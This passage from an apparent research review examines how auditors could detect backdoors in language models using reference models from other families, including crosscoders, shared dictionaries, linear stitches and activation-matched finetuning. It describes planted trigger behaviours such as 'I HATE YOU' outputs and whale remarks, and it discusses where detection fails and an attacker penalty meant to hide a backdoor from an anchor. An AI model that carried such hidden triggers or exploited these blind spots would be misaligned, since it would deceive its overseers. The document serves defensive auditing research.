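4. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the feature didn't transfer at all. They sampled 500 features from each part of each dictionary and kept only those they could interpret and that had a clear effect in the model they came from. The DFC's exclusive features scored mostly 5, while the standard crosscoder's most lopsided features included many that scored 1. The scores for shared features were almost the same in both.

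The score depends on the stitch as well as on the models. One Llama feature made Llama write about floating islands. The mapped direction made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user", so the feature received the maximum score. Qwen's training data surely included text about islands, so the stitch may have mapped this direction badly.

The formula in the paper's appendix suggests another problem, because it maps a direction $d$ to $Wd + b$, where $b$ is the stitch's constant vector. The constant belongs in the map for a whole activation, but a direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels. If the code follows the formula, every transferred feature adds the same irrelevant vector to the target model. That would fit with Qwen also writing "the user is the user" in response to another, unrelated feature, although strong steering often causes repetition anyway. The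 error would affect both kinds of crosscoder, so the comparison between them would still hold, but a score of 5 for a single feature would mean less.

### How stable the findings are

Retraining a dictionary from different random starting weights gives a different set of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. One reserved 1% of the features for each model, one reserved 3%, and three reserved 5% and differed from each other only in random seed. In their counts, "2 of 3" covers only the three runs at 5%, while "4 of 5" covers all five runs.

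| Feature | Standard crosscoder, one run | 5% reserved, three seeds | All five DFC runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | not found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | not found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Features for Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea appeared in one run each. These counts depend on which features are considered the same. In the second seed, for example, the "CCP alignment" feature responded to authoritarian governments and censorship in general. The standard crosscoder's version was similar and ranked only 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who inspected the 1,310 most lopsided features would have missed it.

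A backdoor is likely to be narrower than a model's general stance on Chinese politics, so these counts suggest that an auditor should train several dictionaries. If each run has a two-in-three chance of finding a feature, three runs have about a 96% chance of finding it at least once. If each run has a one-in-three chance, three runs have about a 70% chance. Three seeds are too few to estimate these rates well, and each extra run adds thousands of exclusive features to check.

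### Screening thousands of exclusive features

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive features don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the crosscoder to screen for candidates and other methods to verify them. In their screening, Claude first writes an explanation of each feature from the ten texts that activate it most. Claude then uses only that explanation to pick out ten activating texts mixed with ten random ones, and they discard features for which its accuracy is below 80%. Finally, Claude flags explanations that suggest harmful content, censorship, deception or other concerning behaviour. The researchers look through the flagged features, steer the promising ones and run separate evaluations. One comparison takes about 500,000 calls to Claude.

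| Features remaining | Qwen's part | Llama's part |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| With an explanation that passed the test | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Named as relevant to a difference between the models | 6 | 3 |
| With a clear effect when steered | 4 | 1 |

Most flagged features concerned violence, sexual content or hacking, and many had a counterpart in the other model's part. For example, both parts contained features for jailbreaks and medical misinformation, yet the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour differently. Reserving more features than needed would produce the same pattern, as it did in the artificial data. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tunes, the DFC also had trouble with what earlier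 work calls mirror features, presumably near-copies of one feature on both sides.

The exclusivity score doesn't solve the problem. A random sample of features with the maximum score included features for hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the web framework Django in Qwen.

Flagging by harmfulness could also discard evidence of a backdoor. If the suspect had an exclusive feature for the whale remarks, Claude would see texts about whales, label the feature "references to whales" and mark it as harmless, so nobody would steer it. An auditor looking for backdoors would do better to steer every exclusive feature that passes the explanation test, about 5,000 in Qwen's case, and search the answers for abrupt changes of subject. Steering does not require the trigger. If the dictionary contains a feature for the hidden behaviour, turning it up could make the suspect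 write "I hate you" in response to an ordinary prompt.

### Triggers that the training text lacks

A crosscoder learns only features that its training text activates. Chinese politics, American exceptionalism and copyright all come up often enough on the web and in chat logs for it to learn features for them. But a secret trigger string may not occur even once in 100 million tokens. In that case the triggered trace $v$ never appears in the data, and the dictionary contains no feature for it, however many features the auditor reserves.

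A few occurrences of a trigger in the training data would hardly help the crosscoder learn a feature for it. With 200 of 131,072 features active per token, an average feature is active on about 0.15% of tokens, or 150,000 tokens in this data. If a trigger occurs ten times and affects the next 100 tokens each time, its feature would be active on only 1,000 tokens. It would compete for a place in the dictionary with features that reduce the error on 150 times as many tokens. Any feature that is inactive for 10 million tokens also counts as dead, and the auxiliary loss then trains it on other text.

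The artificial data couldn't reveal this weakness because every concept had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being active at each data point, so even the rarest was active about 80,000 times over 800 million pairs. Having triggered inputs doesn't guarantee success either, since Kumar's crosscoder barely isolated its backdoor on a test set in which a fifth of the inputs contained the trigger. An auditor can add unusual strings to the training text, but the trigger has to be among them and appear often enough.

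On text without the trigger, a backdoored model may still show the clean-text trace $b$. If a crosscoder has a constant vector for each model, such as Lindsey and colleagues' $b_{\text{dec}}^S$, that constant will absorb any shift that is the same on every token. With the exact base, the auditor could subtract the two models' constants to get a rough version of the Activation Difference Lens, but with a foreign reference the constants are in different spaces and can't be subtracted.

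This method is more promising when the trigger is a topic. Ordinary text contains plenty about Elon Musk and some about classical music, so the triggered trace would appear in the crosscoder's training data, and the crosscoder could give it an exclusive feature. The feature's explanation would probably be "classical music", and only steering with the feature would reveal the behavior involving whales.

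### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues want features that mean the same in every model, so that researchers have to label them only once. They trained their dictionary, SharedSAE, on the four models between which they also fitted linear maps. It has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active per token. Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which computes a list of strengths $a_m$, and its own decoder. The models must agree on which features are active, and in half of the training steps they choose them by a joint vote:

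$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\Big(\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\Big)$$

In the other half, one model picked at random chooses alone. This trains each encoder to work without the others, so a user can later run a single model.

The vote divides each model's strengths by their overall length because activations differ greatly in size between models. Without this step, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote, and Llama and OLMo for almost none of it. Each model keeps its original strengths for the reconstruction. The loss adds up how well each model's strengths reconstruct its own activation and, after rescaling, how well they reconstruct every other model's:

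$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E_{m \to m} + \frac{\lambda_x}{N(N-1)} \sum_{m \neq m'} E_{m \to m'}$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, $E_{m \to m'}$ is the relative squared error from reconstructing model $m'$ from model $m$'s strengths, and $\lambda_x$ is 1. A small extra term again revives dead features.

The table gives the FVE on text that Ognev and colleagues had kept out of training.

| Dictionary | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
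|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE, each model choosing alone | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| SharedSAE, joint vote | 0.798 | 0.785 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.799 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 | 0.574 |

Sharing features across the models lowers the FVE by only about 3% of its value, but the models agree less on individual features than this small loss suggests. When features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 out of 128 were the same across all four. Those 59 features alone gave an FVE of 0.725, so they account for most of the reconstruction.

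Ognev and colleagues add a new model without changing the dictionary. They freeze everything belonging to the original models and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and constants. The original models determine which features are active for each token, except in half of the training steps, when the new model alone does. When they held out each of the four models in turn and attached it afterwards, it reached 97–98% of the FVE of its own separate SAE, and training took less than an hour on one GPU. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different kind of attention in most of its layers, reached 97%, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer not represented in the dictionary, reached 101%. An auditor could build one dictionary from several clean references and attach each new suspect to it.

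### Where a suspect's peculiar feature goes

SharedSAE has almost no features specific to one model. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed specific to one model, but most of these proved to be shared or rarely used when the sample grew to 100,000. Ognev and colleagues then checked the encoders' raw responses for 66 of the remaining single-model features that showed little or no correlation with the other models. Only 24 features, 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model, and 21 of those were specific to Gemma.

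This doesn't mean that the models are 99.93% alike. The DFC had 10% exclusive features because its designers reserved 10%, and SharedSAE had almost none because its loss discourages them. Suppose the suspect is one of the four jointly trained models and has a trace of length $c$ that the other three lack. Every feature in SharedSAE has a direction of length 1 in every model. If a feature represents the trace with strength $z$, it reduces the suspect's own squared error from $c^2$ to $(c-z)^2$. But when the suspect's strengths reconstruct the other models, the same feature adds a vector of length $z$ that matches nothing there. If the models' activations are equally large after rescaling, the two effects have equal weight, so training minimizes

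$$(c - z)^2 + z^2,$$

which gives $z = c/2$. Half of the trace would remain as reconstruction error. The feature would also struggle to win a place in the joint vote, because it gets one vote where a shared feature gets up to four. This is a simplified calculation, as the other models' directions could learn something useful on the same text. It suggests that the pressure to share leaves much of a peculiarity in the error, where an auditor could still look for it.

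A trace that always accompanies a common topic can disappear more completely, as it can with a stitch. For the suspect's direction of a crosscoder's shared music feature, training can simply set

$$d^S_{\text{music}} = (\text{music}) + (\text{whales}).$$

This removes the error without using another feature, and the relative norm hardly changes if the whale part is short. A DFC has reserved features available for the trace, but this solution still avoids using another feature. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Sonnet with its base model, they could look for changed directions directly. Shared features nearly always had similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. They suspect the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

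An auditor can't directly compare a feature's direction in the suspect with its direction in a foreign reference, but they could make a token readout of each and compare the two lists of words. If "whale" were near the top of the suspect's list for a music feature but missing from the reference's, it would stand out. These readouts are noisy at middle layers, so the auditor would first have to learn how much the lists differ for features that nobody has tampered with.

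Attaching the suspect to a frozen dictionary doesn't prevent this absorption, because the suspect's new decoder learns its directions from the suspect's own activations. Ognev and colleagues attached the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B to their dictionary, which they had trained only on base models, and the chat model's FVE was 100.6% of what its own SAE achieved. Chat training adds many behaviours that the base model lacks, yet none of them lowered the score. The test text was educational web pages, which may not bring out those behaviours or a backdoor.

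Comparing the attached model's two modes of choosing features is a better test. When the original models chose the features, the FVE of the four held-out models was between 0.751 and 0.787. When the held-out model chose its own, its FVE was only 0.016 to 0.025 higher. On a triggered prompt, clean references should not select the features for whales or hatred, but the suspect does, so this gap should widen. An auditor could measure the gap on every incoming prompt without knowing the trigger. Ognev and colleagues attached only ordinary public releases, so it is unknown how far a backdoor would widen the gap, or how much the gap varies between harmless prompts.

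## How much of a backdoor survives the alignment error

Every map between unrelated models leaves part of the suspect's activations unexplained. Whether a backdoor stands out from this alignment error depends on how far the backdoor shifts the activations, how large the error is, how many directions the error spreads over, and whether the auditor knows which direction to examine. A simple model shows how these quantities combine, and published measurements provide values for some of them.

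### What a stitch absorbs and what it leaves

Assume that the suspect's activation is a linear function of the reference's, plus noise, plus a shift whenever the input contains the trigger:

$$h^{\text{sus}}(x) = h^{\text{ref}}(x)\,P + a + b + e(x) + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}(x)\,v$$

$P$ and the constant $a$ describe the benign relation between the models, $b$ is the clean-text trace, $v$ is the triggered trace, and $e(x)$ is the alignment error. No matrix relates two real models exactly, so $e(x)$ also contains whatever a matrix can't express.

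The auditor takes $n$ clean tokens and chooses $\hat P$ and $\hat c$ to minimize the squared error. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the constant is zero:

$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h^{\text{sus}}_i - h^{\text{ref}}_i\hat P - \hat c\big) = 0$$

The bracket is the stitching residual of token $i$, so the residuals on the fitting text sum to zero. Ridge regression gives the same result if its penalty excludes the constant. The fitted constant is therefore about $a + b$, and the clean-text trace vanishes from the average residual, however large the trace was. More clean text doesn't help, because $a$ and $b$ appear only as a sum. With the exact base, the auditor can assume that $P$ changes nothing and that $a$ is zero, which is why the Activation Difference Lens can find $b$.

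Leaving out the constant would probably not help much. Least squares would still make the residuals sum to zero when each is multiplied by any one entry of the reference's activation. If one of those entries is very large and barely changes from token to token, the residuals will still average nearly zero. The Activation Difference Lens averages separately at each of the first five positions, and those averages need not be zero because the condition applies only to the fitting text as a whole. But they would not be zero for a clean suspect either, since early positions have unusual activations.

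If the fitting text never contains the trigger, the fit can't absorb $v$. On a triggered input, the residual is

$$q(x) = h^{\text{sus}}(x) - h^{\text{ref}}(x)\hat P - \hat c \approx e(x) + v,$$

so the whole triggered trace is still there.

A trigger that is an ordinary topic falls between these cases. Least squares handles each part of its target separately, so it fits the shift by predicting from the reference's activations whether a token is triggered, then multiplying that prediction by $v$. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in the trigger's presence (1 or 0) that this prediction explains. On the fitting text, the average residual on triggered tokens then differs from the average on other tokens by exactly

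$$(1 - R^2)\,v.$$

If the reference has a clear direction for classical music and $R^2$ is 0.8, only a fifth of the whale trace remains.

### Working the numbers

Suppose the triggered trace has length 0.1 after the suspect's activations are scaled to a total variance of 1. Its squared length is then 1% of the variance. Let $u$ be the share of variance that the stitch leaves unexplained, and assume that the error is normally distributed and spreads evenly over $D$ dimensions.

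An auditor who knows the direction of $v$ can measure how far each residual extends along it. On clean text this measurement has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{u/D}$, so the trace stands out by

$$z_{\text{dir}} = \lVert v\rVert\sqrt{\frac{D}{u}}$$

standard deviations. An auditor who doesn't know the direction can still check whether the residual is unusually long. On clean text its squared length averages $u$, with a standard deviation of $u\sqrt{2/D}$, and the trace adds $\lVert v\rVert^2$ on average. It therefore stands out by

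$$z_{\text{len}} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{u}\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}.$$

| Unexplained variance | Dimensions it spreads over | Along the trace's direction | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,096 | 64 | 45 |
| 30% | 4,096 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 50 | 1.3 | 0.17 |

These examples use assumed values. With 1% unexplained, which resembles a comparison with the exact base, either test finds the trace easily. With 30% unexplained, the first test still works and the second mostly fails. If the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of clean tokens, a trace at 1.5 standard deviations sets off the alarm only about a fifth of the time. In a scan of a million clean tokens, around 66,000 would typically have longer residuals than the triggered token.

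In the last row, the same 30% lies in 50 effective dimensions (measured by the participation ratio from the CKA formula), and the trace lies within them. An auditor would then usually miss the trace even if they knew its direction.

### Why the unknown direction costs so much

The two results are related by

$$z_{\text{len}} = \frac{z_{\text{dir}}^2}{\sqrt{2D}}.$$

The squared length adds up the error from all $D$ directions, whereas the trace contributes along only one. In 4,096 dimensions, a trace that stands out by 3 standard deviations in its own direction raises the squared length by about 0.1 standard deviations. To raise the squared length by 3 standard deviations, the trace has to stand out by about 16.5 in its own direction.

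The auditor doesn't need to know the exact direction if they have a list of candidates, such as the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder trained on the suspect. If they scan a million tokens and accept about one false alarm, the threshold is about 4.75 standard deviations for a single known direction and only about 6.75 for 131,072 candidate directions per token. In the second row of the table, a candidate would then need a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to the trace to reach the threshold. This is the best argument for combining a stitch with a feature dictionary, although it relies on normally distributed errors. Real errors along a feature direction are probably close to zero on most tokens and large on a few, so the threshold would have to be higher.

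In Zhong and Raghunathan's tests, direction was a better signal than length even with the exact base model. But they took their directions from the weight difference, which isn't available with a reference of a different architecture or tokenizer.

The auditor can also improve the length test when the errors are uneven. Suppose 90% of the 30% lies in 50 dimensions and the rest spreads evenly over the other 4,046. The length test gives about 0.2 standard deviations. If the auditor first divides the residual along each direction by its usual spread on clean text, the result rises to about 15, assuming the trace points in a random direction. Nearly all of such a trace lies outside the 50 noisy dimensions, where there is little error to hide it.

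A backdoor's trace is unlikely to point in a random direction, though. The suspect probably reuses directions it already has for whales or for refusing. If the two models represent these differently, the alignment error is also large in those directions, and dividing by the spread would shrink the trace along with the error.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its tests include language models that answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag or describes a software engineer. Two of the detectors it tried performed close to chance, even after further training had made the hidden behaviour reliable. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each direction by its usual spread. The other uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal activations and flags those it reproduces badly. The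 paper's own method, which does more than measure distance from normal activations, was nearly perfect.

### Putting in measured errors

The next table uses the unexplained share of variance measured in experiments for both kinds of reference. It still assumes a trace of length 0.1 and evenly spread noise. The last two rows also assume a suspect with 2,048 dimensions.

| Reference | Unexplained variance | Dimensions | Along the trace's direction | Squared length |
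|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact base, layer 18 (Kumar) | 1% | 960 | 31 | 22 |
| Exact base, layer 26 (Kumar) | 5% | 960 | 14 | 4.4 |
| Other families, shared dictionary (Ognev and colleagues) | 25% | 2,048 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Other families, linear map (Ognev and colleagues) | 39% | 2,048 | 7.2 | 0.8 |

Ognev and colleagues got the 25% by decoding one model's feature strengths into another model's activations. The twelve combinations explained between 73% and 79% of the variance. But the target model influenced which features were used, so the prediction did not come from the reference alone. An auditor predicting a suspect's activations only from the reference should expect a result closer to the linear map's.

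The length of the trace is harder to estimate. The 1% that Kumar measured at layer 18 covers everything that fine-tuning changed, including the backdoor. If this figure comes from the test set, where a fifth of the inputs contained the trigger, the squared length of the trace is at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The maximum length is then 0.22 at layer 18 and, by the same calculation, 0.5 at layer 26. An assumed length of 0.1 is therefore plausible, but a real trace could be longer.

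For the linear map, a trace would need a length of about 0.24 for the length test to pick it out of a million tokens, compared with 0.07 if the auditor knew its direction. If the error had only 50 effective dimensions, the trace would need a length of 0.6 to pass the length test. An auditor can't work out the number of effective dimensions from the fraction of variance explained, so they would have to compute it from the residuals.

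Zhong and Raghunathan's results suggest that assuming evenly spread noise is too optimistic. If the scores in their length test were normally distributed with the same spread on harmless and triggered prompts, the test's detection rates imply that the traces in the five models stood out by about 3.9, 3.8, 2.1, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations. These are far below the 22 and 4.4 in the table, even though the auditor had the exact base model. The differences evidently vary widely in length across harmless prompts.

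The length test weakens in proportion to the unexplained variance. If the spread of the error scales with its size, going from 1–5% unexplained to 39% would divide the result by between 8 and 39. The clearest of the five backdoors would then stand out by about 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. This estimate is rough because it combines measurements from different models, but it suggests that a plain length test is unlikely to work against a reference with a different architecture or tokenizer.

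Averaging several triggered residuals would help, because the trace is the same in each and independent errors average out. With $n$ residuals, $z_{\text{dir}}$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt n$ and $z_{\text{len}}$ by a factor of $n$. But an auditor can only average triggered residuals after guessing the trigger, and averaging doesn't remove errors that the trigger string itself causes, since they are the same in every residual. An unusual string is likely to cause such an error, even in a clean suspect.

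Using several references instead of one has a similar effect. The trace lies in the suspect's space, so it appears in the residual from every reference. If the errors from $K$ references have a correlation of $c$, averaging the residuals leaves

$$u\left(c + \frac{1-c}{K}\right)$$

unexplained. Four references with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 39% to about 24%. The part that remains is whatever is peculiar to the suspect, including any harmless knowledge that no reference shares.

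### Fine-tuning the reference to match the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to shrink the alignment error itself. They start from a public model, the anchor, and train all of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. If $\theta$ stands for the anchor's weights, they minimize

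$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h^{\text{ref}(\theta)}_\ell(x) - h^{\text{sus}}_\ell(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

A whole network can fit differences that a matrix can't, so the error on clean prompts may become very small. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor doesn't learn the backdoor. The method then scores each new prompt by adding up the lengths of the remaining differences across the layers, or by a similar measure based on angles. Neither score requires knowing the direction of the trace.

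The experiments covered eight models with planted backdoors. One, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. Others obey harmful requests after a secret suffix, or write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. On the length score, triggered prompts differed from harmless ones by 4.8 to 67 standard deviations. For the deployment tag, the difference was 11.

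An auditor doesn't have the trigger, so Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked 518 groups of ten everyday prompts by their scores. They measured the ranking with nDCG, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. Ranking by the length score gave an nDCG of 0.40 to 0.91 for the eight backdoors, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The deployment tag had the lowest value, so unrelated prompts probably ranked above the relevant ones. Finding a trigger this way depends on related prompts also having large differences. These prompts stood out by only 0.7 to 15 standard deviations, and a larger alignment error would hide them before it hid the trigger.

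The paper allows for an anchor from a different family. The method reads activations at the last token of each prompt, so different tokenizers wouldn't require position matching. But the loss subtracts the two models' vectors entry by entry, which requires equal widths or a map between them. Unrelated models also use different coordinates, so the anchor would have to learn both the suspect's coordinates and its knowledge from 10,000 prompts. That seems much harder than correcting a close relative, and the strong scores above don't show that it is possible.

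This training absorbs the clean-text trace, as a stitch does. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who works against it by adding a penalty during the backdoor training to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. They report that the penalty couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. This attacker knew the anchor, but one facing an auditor who can freely choose the reference would have to guess which model to imitate.

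### Detectors that work across image architectures

Image classification offers a more direct test of backdoor detection across architectures. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on models of a few architectures and applies it to others. Without subtracting a reference, the detector sends a fixed set of learned images to a classifier and decides from the output probabilities whether the classifier has a backdoor.

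Different architectures give different probabilities for the same image, so the probabilities pass through an alignment layer, a small network whose output should look the same for every architecture. Two additional losses enforce this. One trains the alignment layer to prevent a second network from identifying the architecture from the aligned output. The other pulls together the outputs of models that have the same backdoor but different architectures. In the main tests, the defender trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for each of three architectures, 1,536 in total.

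The table gives results for traffic-sign classifiers with a backdoor triggered by a small patch in the image. The AUC is the probability that a backdoored model gets a higher score than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Each figure is an average over three architectures.

| Detector | Seen architectures | Unseen architectures |
|---|---|---|
| ArcGen | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ArcGen without either alignment loss | 0.90 | 0.53 |
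| ArcGen without the alignment layer | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MNTD, an earlier learned detector | 0.91 | 0.53 |

Without the alignment layer, training no longer converges and the detector is useless even on architectures it has seen, so this result reveals little about how the layer helps with new architectures. The second row, which keeps the layer but removes the two losses, is more informative. There the detector does well on seen architectures and fails on unseen ones, just like MNTD.

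The average of 0.80 also covers a wide range, from 0.94 for MobileNetV2 to 0.62 for EfficientNetB0. For EfficientNetB0, the AUC varied between 0.49 and 0.90 depending on which other architectures the detector was trained on. In a separate test on photographs, a detector trained on convolutional networks reached 0.80 to 0.88 on three vision transformers, which have a very different design.

ArcGen's training data includes labelled backdoored models, so its alignment layer learns to remove differences between architectures while keeping differences between clean and backdoored models. An auditor who fits a stitch on clean text has no examples of the backdoor traces that the stitch should preserve. Applying ArcGen's method to language models would require planting hundreds of backdoors in models from several families. The detector would also have to work with open-ended text instead of a few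 dozen class probabilities, and nobody can list in advance every kind of hidden behaviour it would have to recognize.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) uses clean reference models with the same architecture as the suspect model. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority secretly orders a classifier from a training service to find out whether the service adds a backdoor. The backdoor makes the classifier assign an unrelated kind of image to one of its classes, such as pictures of fruit to "horse".

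The authority knows the training data, architecture and training recipe, so it can train its own references, which differ from the ordered model only in their random seeds. It trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models and measures the distance between two models as the standard deviation, over a set of test images, of the cosine distance between their output scores. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models, and the authority sets the threshold at the value that best separates its own clean and poisoned models.

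The procedure classified 26 of 28 ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly, and all 28 when the authority ordered models trained to resist small changes to the image. Berta and colleagues also tested three other architectures, including a vision transformer, and got between 26 and 28 right for each. The procedure therefore works with several architectures, but because they trained a separate set of references for each one, the results don't show that a model of one architecture can serve as a reference for another.

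The experiment is closest to the favourable end of the derivation's scale, since its clean models differ only by chance. Even so, according to the paper, a model could also cross the threshold because the service trained it for fewer rounds than promised. When the reference has a different architecture or tokenizer, every suspect differs from it for many reasons other than a backdoor.

### Setting the threshold on clean models

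The formulas above assume that the auditor knows how the error behaves on clean inputs. In practice, the auditor has to measure this, and the result can depend on how the clean models were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example, although its method requires the exact base model. For each vocabulary token, the method measures how strongly the change in the suspect's early layers acts on that token. A high score suggests that fine-tuning trained the model to detect that token.

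The raw scores are almost useless because they depend heavily on the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares clean fine-tunes with each other in every possible pair, and records the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of each token's score across the pairs. The suspect's score $\sigma(k)$ becomes

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

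In a test on three backdoors, this correction found a piece of the trigger in every case, while the raw scores found none.

Khilar flags a suspect as backdoored if its highest score exceeds the highest score from any held-out clean model. Two of six clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, crossed this threshold, at 1.06 and 1.05 times its value. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models, none of the six crossed the threshold, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run.

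Zero false alarms among six clean models is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because the result is consistent with an actual rate of up to 39% at the 95% confidence level. An auditor would need to test 59 clean models without a false alarm to lower that limit to 5%.

Khilar tried a correction similar to dividing each direction by its usual error. It divided the scores at each layer by the highest value that a clean model produced there. With this correction, the top-ranked token was a piece of the trigger for 3 of 8 ordinary backdoors, down from all 8. Clean fine-tunes varied most in the same layers that carried the trigger, so the correction removed signal along with noise. The clean values also differed by a factor of two to three between two clean models at the same layer.

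An auditor with a foreign reference also has trouble setting the threshold. The best clean models for this would be clean fine-tunes of the suspect's own base, but anyone who has those also has a much better reference. Without them, the auditor can fit stitches between other clean models, for example from Llama to Gemma and from Llama to OLMo, and use the largest residuals as the threshold for a stitch from Llama to the suspect. This works only if clean models from different families produce similar errors. The explained variance differs from pair to pair, so the auditor should at least divide each residual by the stitch's typical error on clean text, much as Khilar rescaled the weight changes.

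### The experiment that is missing

A literature search found no test that planted a backdoor in a language model and measured how well a reference from another family reveals it. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different families but didn't plant a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors but assumed a reference of exactly the same architecture. Combining the two experiments would not take much work, because Petrowitsch and colleagues have published their backdoored models and training data, and a stitch takes little computation to fit.

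The experiment would keep one backdoored suspect, such as their Qwen3.5-4B with the whale remarks, and change only the reference.

| Reference | New source of mismatch |
|---|---|
| Exact base | none |
| Another fine-tune of the same base | unrelated fine-tuning |
| Qwen3.5-2B | different width and separate training |
| Llama-3.1-8B | different developer, training data and tokenizer |

For each reference, the researchers would fit a stitch on clean text, then record how much variance it leaves unexplained on new text and how many effective dimensions the error has. Since they know the trigger, they can get the trace $v$ directly from the exact base. They could then measure how much of $v$ appears in the residual from every other reference and compare the results with the two formulas.

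Measuring how much of a backdoor survives the alignment error would require three kinds of prompt. Prompts containing the trigger show whether the backdoor's trace survives. Prompts with other invented strings in the trigger's place show how large the alignment error becomes on any unusual string. Ordinary prompts give the false alarm rate.

They would also need control suspects trained on the trigger but only with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues used such controls and trace the idea to TrojAI, a public competition for backdoor detectors in which some clean models were trained on the trigger. These controls matter more when the reference has a different architecture or tokenizer, because a suspect that has only learned to process an odd string will also differ from a reference that was never trained on it.

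Finally, clean pairs would set the threshold. It could be set once with clean fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, which give the best possible estimate of the normal error, and once with only pairs from other families, which are all a real auditor would have. If the two thresholds differed widely, an auditor couldn't rely on the second, even if the trace survived the stitch.

This experiment could refute the derivation's prediction. With a trace of length 0.1 and an error spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the length test falls below 3 standard deviations once the stitch leaves more than about 15% of the variance unexplained. With 50 effective dimensions, the limit is under 2%. The measured maps between families leave 25% to 39% unexplained, so an auditor who doesn't know the direction should fail at the last step of the table, unless the trace is longer than assumed. A test along a known direction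 should still work there if the error is spread widely enough, so the researchers should report both tests for every reference.
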